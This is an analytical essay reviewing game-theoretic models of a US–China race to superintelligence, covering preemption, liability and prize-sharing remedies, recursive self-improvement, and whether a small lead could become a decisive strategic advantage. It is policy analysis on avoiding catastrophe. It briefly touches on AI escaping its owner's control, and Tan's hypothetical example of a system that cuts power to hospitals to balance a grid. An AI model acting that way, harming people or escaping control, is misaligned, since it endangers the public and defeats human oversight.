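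Is C high enough? Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive it as high. They point to the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, the American executive order on AI safety that October, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the next month, and the international network of safety institutes agreed in 2024. These events are evidence of concern, but they don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory, which is what C measures. American policy has also since moved the other way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

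### Slowing down or stopping

When both states pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, they still develop superintelligence, but slowly and with perfect safety, so one state still wins and the other loses. This differs from a moratorium in the usual sense, in which nobody builds superintelligence. RAND's version of restraint is similar to the pause, because one country is still certain to reach AGI.

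The game changes if the halt is permanent. Suppose two halted states both keep the status quo and a lone racer is sure to win. With the other numbers unchanged, racing alone yields 0.85 − 0.15C. If the status quo is worth 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat, a joint halt is stable once C exceeds 2.3. If the status quo is no better than defeat, C must exceed 5.7. Halting while the rival races is never the better choice, because the halted state is certain to lose and faces the same 15% risk of catastrophe. Safe Harmony disappears, and mutual racing is an equilibrium at every C, as it is in RAND's game.

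A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, models a halt of this sort. If nobody builds, nothing changes and both sides get 0. If one side builds, it either wins or loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for everyone. Let V be the value of winning and D the harm of a disaster. Building alone then beats a joint halt only if the probability of disaster is below

V / (V + D).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a coordination game.

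The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI breaks the analogy with nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, but people who fear AGI think that building it is the same as using it. A country that abstains therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concluded that abstaining makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%. In the post's model, that threshold is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, which would be enough to justify abstaining if doom were more than 9 times as bad as victory is good.

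One commenter on the post sees a difficulty with the ratio, because a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see victory as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever. V is then enormous for that leader, and the threshold rises. Which game two countries are in can therefore depend on whose payoffs drive their decisions.

The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, because nobody loses in a joint halt. But the worse losing would be, the more confident a state must be that its rival will halt before it should halt too. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a disaster 9 times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should halt if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to halt. If defeat is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62%. Fear of the other side's victory is therefore a reason to want good verification,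 but it can't turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma in this model. It can in RAND's game, where somebody always comes second.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for racing in 2024. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he grants that governments may come to take safety seriously, but argues that a government that understands AGI well enough to fear it will also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind permanently. He expects any arms-control deal to be unstable in a tight race because breaking out of it would be too easy, and he thinks such a deal has worse prospects than climate treaties.

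In RAND's terms, Aschenbrenner claims that A − B is very large and x is close to 0. He also claims that h is high during an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors), and the grim trigger stops working when h is high. If he is right on all three points, only a very large c could make restraint stable.

Official American policy has used similar language. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is titled *Winning the Race* and stresses national leadership in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such a slogan suggests a high winner's advantage but doesn't give a value for c.

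In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published jointly by Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps sets out an argument that speed could make the world more stable. Part of the argument is that AGI might be less prone to emotion and bias than human leaders, and so might reduce the risk of war by miscalculation. If so, some of what RAND's model includes in c would be a benefit. But a slower, more careful project would also deliver that benefit, so the argument favours racing only if the delay itself is dangerous.

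### The reply from the racers' own premises

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence did give its first owner a decisive military advantage, loss of control would be both more likely and as harmful as it could be. A system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control. Such an advantage would also require a sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and a race adds pressure to cut corners.

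Secrecy doesn't solve the leader's problem. If rivals can steal its work, they keep pace and the lead is worth little. If they can't, they have a reason to use force before the leader finishes. And if they believe they can still win, the race must be so close that there is no time to spare for safety. Even a victory that avoided these problems would bring the danger of a coup at home, which could destroy the democracy the race was meant to defend.

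Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that the race is a coordination game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still work. The inference is sound for numbers like these, but nobody has measured the payoffs, and the threshold is low mainly because they assume joint restraint is worth much more than racing alone.

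Their assumption about what states want matters even more. They treat states as defensive realists, which care above all about survival and don't seek to dominate others. Such a state races only to avoid being at a rival's mercy. If nobody builds superintelligence, the state already has the safety that winning would bring. V is then close to zero in the forum post's formula, and any appreciable risk of disaster makes restraint the better choice as long as the rival also holds back.

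A state with other ambitions might disagree. It may want the cures and the growth, or supremacy itself. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell. If a government shared this hope, V would be large, and the government would race against a restrained rival unless the risk were also large.

Even a purely defensive state may race if it has no agreement to rely on. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make holding back the safer choice. A government could therefore race without being in a prisoner's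 dilemma.

Much also depends on what each side believes about its rival. *Triple Risk* argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is correct and the game is a coordination game, an American sprint would give China the reason to race that it now lacks. The paper adds that at most one side can win, and that the winner might not be the United States. Its assessment of China is the weak point, because intentions can change and a secret programme would look much like restraint.

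The argument from the racers' premises applies only to a dash for superintelligence that would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological lead over China, which they think is possible without such a dash. When winning brings a smaller advantage, racing is less dangerous as well as less tempting, and the result can be a prisoner's dilemma again. In RAND's game, halving the winner's advantage from 80 to 40 lowers the threshold from 16 to 8, and a cost of 5 would fall below it. Much of today's competition over chips, products and military applications may be a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, even if a dash for superintelligence would not be.

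### How the game changes along the way

A single game may not describe the whole race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a series of games, each building on the last. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Defecting here means sabotaging the rival's programme, whereas in the RAND game of Abraham and colleagues it means only speeding up one's own.

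Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilizing weapons that breakthroughs on the way to AGI might produce), followed by repeated play and the possibility of striking first. He finds that each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can sustain restraint, but the two results are compatible. Repetition helps only if a betrayed state can still punish the betrayal later, and a rival that might acquire a wonder weapon or strike first could take that ability away.

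Only Root's last extension could lead to cooperation. It adds dangers that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous capabilities to others. Once these dangers are large enough, the two powers may have a common interest in stopping proliferation. The dangers correspond to RAND's c, except that they grow over time.

As AGI approaches, the shared danger therefore rises, which favours restraint, but the time left to punish a defector runs out, which favours racing. The static models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues imply that joint restraint is stable when the shared danger is large enough. Tan reaches a contrary result in *The Suicide Region* for a race already under way.

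## Does a shared catastrophe deter a race under way?

Tan (2026), a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the shared danger stops mattering once a race has started. The paper, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, builds on economic models of timing, in which players choose when to act.

### Why competitors move too early

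Uncertainty is a reason to wait. Suppose a firm can pay 8 now for a project that has an even chance of being worth 20 or nothing. Investing at once gains the firm 10 − 8 = 2 on average. If it can wait a year, learn what the project is worth and invest only in the good case, the average gain is 0.5 × (20 − 8) = 6. Economists call the extra 4 the option value of delay. But if a rival will take the whole market during that year, waiting is worth nothing, so the firm invests at once for an average gain of 2.

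*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses how this pressure affects when firms adopt a technology. If one firm plans to adopt in year ten, its rival may do better by adopting in year nine, which gives the first firm a reason to adopt in year eight. With two firms, the planned date keeps moving earlier until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second. But if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at the later date that suits them best.

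Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, adds uncertainty about whether the research will succeed and what the patent will be worth. In one type of equilibrium, one firm invests earlier than the other, and competition reduces the value of waiting. In another, both firms wait even longer than they would if they cooperated, because each fears that investing would start a patent race.

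In these models, a firm whose project fails loses only what it spent. A failed AI might also harm the competitors that stayed out.

### How the catastrophe drops out

Tan models two equally capable states. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of deploying it and S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. The AGI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, each state suffers a harm of D. The expected payoffs are

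leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state wants to lead as soon as the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it disappears from the comparison. The states are indifferent between leading and following when V equals

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

This is the preemption threshold, and it doesn't contain D. A state that looked only at whether deployment was worth the risk would wait until its own payoff as leader was above zero, which requires V to exceed

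(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

A social planner who added up both states' payoffs would wait longer still, until V exceeded

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π,

because the harm falls on both states. With I = 8, S = 0 and π = 0.8, the thresholds are:

| | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing states deploy above** | V = 10 | V = 10 |
| **Deployment is worth the risk to the leader above** | V = 35 | V = 60 |
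| **The planner deploys above** | V = 60 | V = 110 |

Tan calls the gap between the top two thresholds the "suicide region". When D is 100, it runs from 10 to 35. If V is 20, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower expects −20. Both states would be better off if neither deployed and each got 0, but a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy prefers to go first. When D doubles, the payoffs fall to −32 and −40, so going first is still better by 8, and the suicide region is twice as wide.

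*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reaches a similar result for firms. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Tan's model is therefore not the only one in which competition can lead rational players to race at an expected loss.

The size of the harm cancels out, but its probability still matters because an AI that fails wins no prize. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the preemption threshold doubles from 10 to 20. The formulas give defeat a payoff of zero, although Tan describes it as a loss of sovereignty. If the follower lost 5 whenever the leader's AI worked, the threshold would fall from 10 to 5.

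If a state thinks its rival is less careful, the harm affects its decision again, but as a reason to race. For example, a state might believe that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. When D is 100, its threshold then falls from 10 to 3.75. When D is 200, it would deploy an AGI of no value just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and attributes this kind of reasoning to Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Both sides can believe they are the more careful one, although at most one of them is right.

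### The comparison with nuclear war

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off. Here π is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and a state that waits keeps the status quo, worth 0. A first strike pays only if V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With the same numbers as before, doubling D raises this threshold from 35 to 60, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. A secure second-strike capability brings π close to zero, which makes the threshold very large.

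The contrast depends on what each state expects its rival to do. Tan assumes that a nuclear rival won't strike if left alone, whereas an AI rival will deploy. A nuclear state that expected an attack would be much closer to an AI racer's position. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives illustrative payoffs for that case. Each side gets 0 if neither strikes, −2 if it alone strikes, −4 if both strike and −5 if only the other does. Restraint is best if the other side will hold back, but striking is best if it won't, because a strike may destroy some of the other side's missiles before they can be used. If both arsenals are perfectly secure, that reason to strike disappears.

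Secure nuclear arsenals make it safe to wait, but nothing in Tan's model makes waiting safe in an AI race. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of this argument for policymakers, according to which Washington and Beijing both understand that AI is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more. Tan's formulas cannot establish whether the two governments believe this.

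### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes changing the payoffs, using liability to reduce the gain from going first and prize-sharing to reduce the loss from coming second.

Under liability, the leader pays an extra amount P if its AGI proves unsafe. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel, and the preemption threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π).

If S is 0, this threshold equals the planner's when P = 2D. In the example with D at 100, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 10 to 60.

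Nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit it beforehand in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. This rule is harsher than the one in his formula, where the leader pays only if the AGI fails. Because the loss would be certain, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D would be enough, which is 40 instead of 200.

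Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best for severe disasters that people survive, and that even a partial deposit would raise the threshold. Liability also needs an authority that can make the developer pay. Companies answer to governments, but the United States and China have no such authority above them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support to payment in advance. In its game, only the unsafe player risks losing everything. Without that risk, two players who are always unsafe get 68 each, compared with 59 each for two who are always safe. The unsafe pair does worse once the risk exceeds about 13%, but the unsafe choice still earns more in every round. A penalty only at the end may therefore have less effect than a deposit that a developer loses on deployment.

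Under prize-sharing, the follower gets part of the value of a safe AGI. The preemption threshold equals the planner's when the follower's share is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, the required share is 20/48, or about 42%. It rises with D but stays below half. At exactly half, no state would want to lead, because the follower would get the same benefit without the cost of deployment.

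The two remedies affect the leader differently. With a liability of 200, a leader that deploys at V = 60 still expects a payoff of −20, the same as the follower's. It has waited until deployment is worthwhile for the two states together (if somebody receives the liability payment), but it still acts because it fears coming second. With a 42% share for the follower, both states expect a payoff of 0 at V = 60, so the leader no longer deploys at a loss. This fits Fudenberg and Tirole's finding that competitors can wait when there is little to gain from going first. But income from AI is easier to divide than military supremacy, and Tan's model includes both in V.

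### What changes if one side waits

Tan attributes his disagreement with RAND to timing. He says Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, while in his own model the rival is already racing. He is right about that difference, but the shared harm also cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' model once the rival races, which is why mutual racing is always an equilibrium in their game. The shared harm affects the decision to race only if the rival might hold back.

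The same is true of Tan's model if waiting no longer guarantees that the rival will deploy. Suppose that if a state waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise neither ever does. With V at 20 and D at 100, deploying gives −12 and waiting gives −20q, so the state deploys only if it thinks q is above 60%. This threshold rises to 80% if D is 200 and to 96% if D is 1,000. A large enough catastrophe therefore deters any state that has some doubt about its rival, and D stops affecting the decision only when q is 100%.

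Many opponents of a pause assume something similar. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of Roussel and colleagues' paper, quotes an American Enterprise Institute argument that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Tan accepts that information about the rival can change the result. If monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would again consider whether deployment was worth the risk, and in the example it would wait until V reached 35. Near the end of a race, though, a laggard might learn from monitoring that it was about to lose and respond by deploying an unfinished system.

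Even if the rival is certain to race, D cancels out of a state's decision only if that state's restraint would leave the total risk unchanged. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) shows this in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* with two players who choose whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which then builds a better one. A player gains 1 by starting but brings an expected harm of r to both players. Suppose the rival has started. If the harms add up, the other player gets 1 − 2r by starting too and −r by abstaining, so abstaining is better when r is above 1. If a second project adds no danger, the payoffs are 1 − r and −r, so starting is better whatever r is. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere in between.

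To compare these assumptions with those of Roussel and colleagues, suppose a state faces a rival that is certain to race. Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, the state would gain 8 by racing too. An AI built in a hurry has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| | Risk if the state races too | Risk if it holds back | It holds back if D is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One side builds the AI, and both are equally careless** | 20% | 20% | no value of D |
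| **Both sides build, and either AI can cause a disaster** | 36% | 20% | 50 |
| **One side builds, but a careful state still wins 25% of the time and builds safely** | 20% | 15% | 160 |

In Tan's and RAND's models, restraint leaves the risk at 20%. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful winner is safe, so in their example a pause by one of two equal racers lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. D therefore doesn't cancel in their model, but the reduction is so small that D must be very large before restraint becomes dominant.

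Each assumption suits a different part of a race. Restraint is least likely to reduce the risk in the last days of a close race, when both states have a system ready and have built it by similar methods. The two systems may then share the same flaw, in which case it hardly matters which state deploys. Earlier on, separate projects can have separate accidents, and each has models that someone could steal or misuse, so a project that slows down removes some of the danger even if its rival carries on. The assumption of a careful winner is plausible when the leader can give up part of its lead and still finish first. This reason for restraint weakens as the lead shrinks, so a state could have good reason to be careful for most of the race and lose it just before the end.

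Conitzer also suggests that habit may explain why players are so sure their rivals will race. He imagines two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well do so too, since the house will burn down either way. It is odd that either expects the other to start, but they always used tiny candles, which did no harm, and they still expect each other to light candles now that the shops sell only large ones. Similarly, companies are used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious AI, so they expect the same with recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the certainty in Tan's model is partly left over from a time when racing was less dangerous, and the players could revise it together.

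### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not change the race by itself. Many people expect such a "warning shot" and think it would affect AI as Chernobyl affected nuclear power. Tan's examples include a trading program that sets off a financial crash and a system that cuts off power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid. After such a disaster, states might conclude that D was larger than they had thought, but D doesn't affect the preemption threshold. They might even speed up if each believed its own precautions were better than its rival's. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to bring about liability or prize-sharing.

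His own formula gives reasons to doubt the prediction. States would also learn from a disaster how likely AI is to fail. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would rise from 10 to 20 without any new law or treaty. A public disaster could also make each state less sure that its rival would press on, because each would see the other's alarm. With V at 20, a state that is 75% sure its rival will deploy goes first if it thinks D is 100, but waits if it thinks D is 200.

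Abraham and colleagues also mention that even minor accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls development and makes finishing first less valuable. In Tan's terms, this would lower V or raise I. For the prospect of a backlash to deter a government, it would have to expect its rival to be affected too, since a delay only at home would leave it further behind.

Tan's evidence is that the United States and China accelerated AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk. He also cites OpenAI's disbanding in May 2024 of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more capable AI. But officials who didn't believe the warnings would also have accelerated. Hacking incidents are closer to a real test, because they are harm that has already occurred. Conitzer writes that several of them have shown beyond doubt that current AI endangers cybersecurity,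 and that companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement anyway. But he also reports disagreement about how much of the responsibility lies with the AI and how much with the people who instructed it, so the incidents may not have changed anyone's estimate of D or π by much.

A pause after an incident would not necessarily refute Tan either. In his model, a leader that knows its rival is far from deploying has time to stop and fix a flaw before carrying on. The evidence against him would be stronger if a developer held back after a disaster even though it believed a rival was about to deploy.

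## Can a small lead become a large one?

The leader in AI is usually a few months ahead, so it could gain a decisive strategic advantage only if its lead grew or if a few months came to matter much more than they do now.

### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose that some measure of AI capability, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, doubles at regular intervals. If the laggard follows the leader's path some months later, the leader's capability is higher by a factor of

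2^(lead / doubling time).

| Lead | Doubling time | Leader's capability divided by laggard's |
|---|---|---|
| **4 months** | 4 months | 2 |
| **12 months** | 4 months | 8 |
| **4 months** | 12 days | about 1,000 |
| **2 weeks** | 12 days | about 2 |

If progress becomes ten times faster, the doubling time falls from about four months to 12 days. A four-month lead then gives a ratio of about 1,000 instead of 2, but if the lead shrinks to two weeks, the ratio is still about 2. Faster progress therefore makes a lead more valuable only if the lead doesn't shrink in proportion. The ratio also depends on the measure, and a system that can complete tasks twice as long does not make its owner twice as powerful.

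### Does a lead shrink when progress speeds up?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world, though many people expect rivals to stay close together in such a gradual transition.

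Several times in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. A project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. It would need to keep more secrets than any single rival, but it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world. The lead could survive some leaks. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

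Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose that every 100 new ideas double an AI's capability, that the leader has 100 ideas the laggard lacks, and that each side gains 25 ideas a month. The leader is then four months ahead. If the pace rises to 250 ideas a month and the lead grows to 120 ideas, the lead in time shrinks to about two weeks, although the leader's capability advantage rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2.3.

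How a lead changes depends on where the acceleration comes from. If each project uses only its own discoveries, the laggard repeats the leader's path after the same delay. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most progress is public, it speeds up both projects at once, and the delay shrinks.

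His correction removes the main reason to think that speed by itself favours the leader. If the lead a project needs and the lead it has both shrink tenfold, the project is no closer to dominance. He still thought a decisive lead was more likely than in earlier accelerations, partly because spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, though this does not follow from his model. He also guessed, again without deriving it from the model, that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

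A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that people spy, talk and copy at an ordinary human pace however fast the research goes. If a secret always takes six months to get out, a leader that relies on secrets can stay six months ahead. A six-month lead makes the leader about 3 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every four months, and about 33,000 times as capable if it doubles every 12 days. But AI could also speed up hacking and copying, so the argument depends on AI helping the leader's defences more. The commenter expects that it will, which may be right.

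### When AI speeds up AI research

Developers already use AI to improve AI, which gives the leader better tools for extending its lead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, in which this loop would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips.

Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. But each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

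(effect of existing efficiency on the rate of discovery) + (effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and a leader that stays a fixed time ahead is always ahead by the same factor. If the total is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and that factor increases. If it is below 1, progress slows and the factor shrinks. With elasticities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the total is 0.7. Without extra chips, progress would slow even if AI did all the research, so full automation does not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

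To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three numbers that must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, or how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. They set it at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research productivity rises when AI capability rises by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The third is how strongly capability responds to efficiency, which they put at 6.5. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising lately.

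At 9%, the product is about 0.6. If it stayed there, the loop would eventually multiply the growth from extra people and chips by about 2.4, but it could not keep accelerating without them.

The finding that the threshold is still some way off is sensitive to the growth rates assumed. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly growth for the whole training process. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. The threshold could also be higher than 15% if total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, because the return to research would then be lower. This is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown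 100-fold in six months.

The evidence on productivity is no firmer. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and an approximately eightfold rise in lines of code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that the upward trend is clearer than the size of these gains. The productivity figures are users' own reports, and the increase in code need not mean a proportional increase in discoveries.

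Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI proposes ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, the supply of chips limits how fast the laboratory can progress. AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps in training each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing power needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. Growth would speed up temporarily, until the other step became the limit.

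An acceleration could also be limited to some tasks. AI may become much better at optimizing algorithms, where results are easy to check, than at running a factory or planning a military campaign. A developer could then gain a huge lead in AI research but a much smaller one in the capabilities that give it power over other states.

Revenue can add a second loop, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that the two loops meet if their strengths add up to 1. If the research loop contributes 0.6, the money loop must supply the other 0.4. By their formula, the money loop would supply that much if each one-point gain in capability raised a developer's budget by about 6%, even if the money paid only for larger training runs. Revenue at frontier companies has roughly tripled each year, but investors still finance most of their spending. A leader's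 ability to reinvest therefore depends on whether investors expect it to keep its lead.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, asks whether a country could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size stays the same. But once AI and robots can do all work, output can pay for more AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth might keep speeding up. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

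In its simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a fairly small lead can become enormous. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and at first grows at 2% a year while the smaller one grows at 1%. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40, and 51 times after 49. The formula gives infinite output in year 50, so it must fail before then.

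If the other countries trade with one another, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow their combined economy. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

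No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms in many countries. Cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level for a while. A government might accept that if it expected its economy to double at least once a year afterwards. Members of a winning bloc might also hesitate because a majority of them could later cut off the rest and outgrow them. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could overcome that fear. A single country would not face it, since its government could stop a region from breaking away.

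The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle. A laggard can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. After AGI, an American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. American AI companies would compete to sell this service, and the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that excludes authoritarian states.

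A country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead after others caught up in technology. It is an open question whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of that energy.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

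Sytsma models how a lead interacts with the spread of technology. He tracks the gap in the quality of two blocs' AI, x, and the gap in how widely they use it, z. Both are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. After the initial head start ends, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

change in x = λ₁x + βz

change in z = ρx + λ₂z.

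A negative λ means that a gap closes by itself as the laggard copies the leader. When λ is −0.2, the gap halves in about three and a half years. β measures how much the leader learns from wider use of AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. The gaps close only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ.

If both λs are −0.2, their product is 0.04, and the lead grows only if βρ is larger than that. With β and ρ both at 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though each gap would have closed on its own. Economic dominance therefore does not require AI that improves itself. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because the leader's higher income lets it buy more of the scarce chips.

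Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. Between 20% and 24% of the runs converged, and in 39% to 62% the leader's income reached 100 times the laggard's, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. To reach that gap, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the laggard. In the remaining runs the gap was also growing, but after 20 years the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how many runs converged.

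These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. A positive λ₁ means that a lead in technology reinforces itself. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of draws, which built divergence into most of the runs. About 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap had a positive λ₁.

The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess. To reach it, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain with the leader despite imitation. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2. He acknowledges that the ranges for β and ρ, from 0 to 1, have no empirical basis. The model also keeps the strength of catch-up constant. If laggards caught up faster as the gap widened, a gap that grows without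 limit in the model could settle at a large but finite size.

The simulations are more useful for comparing responses. Sytsma lets the laggard act once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength package that slows the leader's research and hardware acquisition prevents a 100-fold gap in 68% of runs without self-improving technology, but in only 6% of runs with it. The 68% figure comes from only about 80 runs. Restricting the leader's access to other markets does less, preventing the gap in about 15% and under 1% of runs, respectively. Earlier action works better in both cases, so a laggard that waits to learn which kind of lead it faces may lose its chance to respond.

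### How laggards catch up

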